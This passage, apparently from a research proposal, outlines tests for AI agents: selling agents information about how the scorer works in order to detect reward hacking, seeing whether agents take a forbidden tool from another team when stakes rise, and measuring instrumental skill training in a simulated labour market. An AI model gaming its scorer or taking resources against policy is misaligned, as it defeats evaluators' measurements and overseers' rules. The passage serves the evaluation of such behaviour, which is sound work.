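The researchers could also test for reward hacking by offering to sell agents information about how the scorer works that doesn't help solve the tasks. An agent trying only to solve the tasks would have no reason to buy it, but one trying to raise its score might.

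In the test of unrequested acquisition, the tool would belong to another team, and a written policy would forbid taking it. The researchers would vary the stakes both when the official route is open and when it is blocked, a combination missing from *Instrumental Choices*. If agents weigh the benefit of a shortcut against the rule, higher stakes should lead to more shortcuts only when the route is blocked.

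Some agents might pass these tests because training gave them a habit of responding to fees. The tests should therefore use a kind of resource and a currency that the agent hasn't encountered in training, and they should cover skills as well as tools. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) offers a suitable setting, a simulated labour market in which each agent must choose in every round between training a skill and bidding for work. If the number of rounds is fixed, an agent that reasons instrumentally should train early and stop near the end, when few jobs are left in which to use a new skill.
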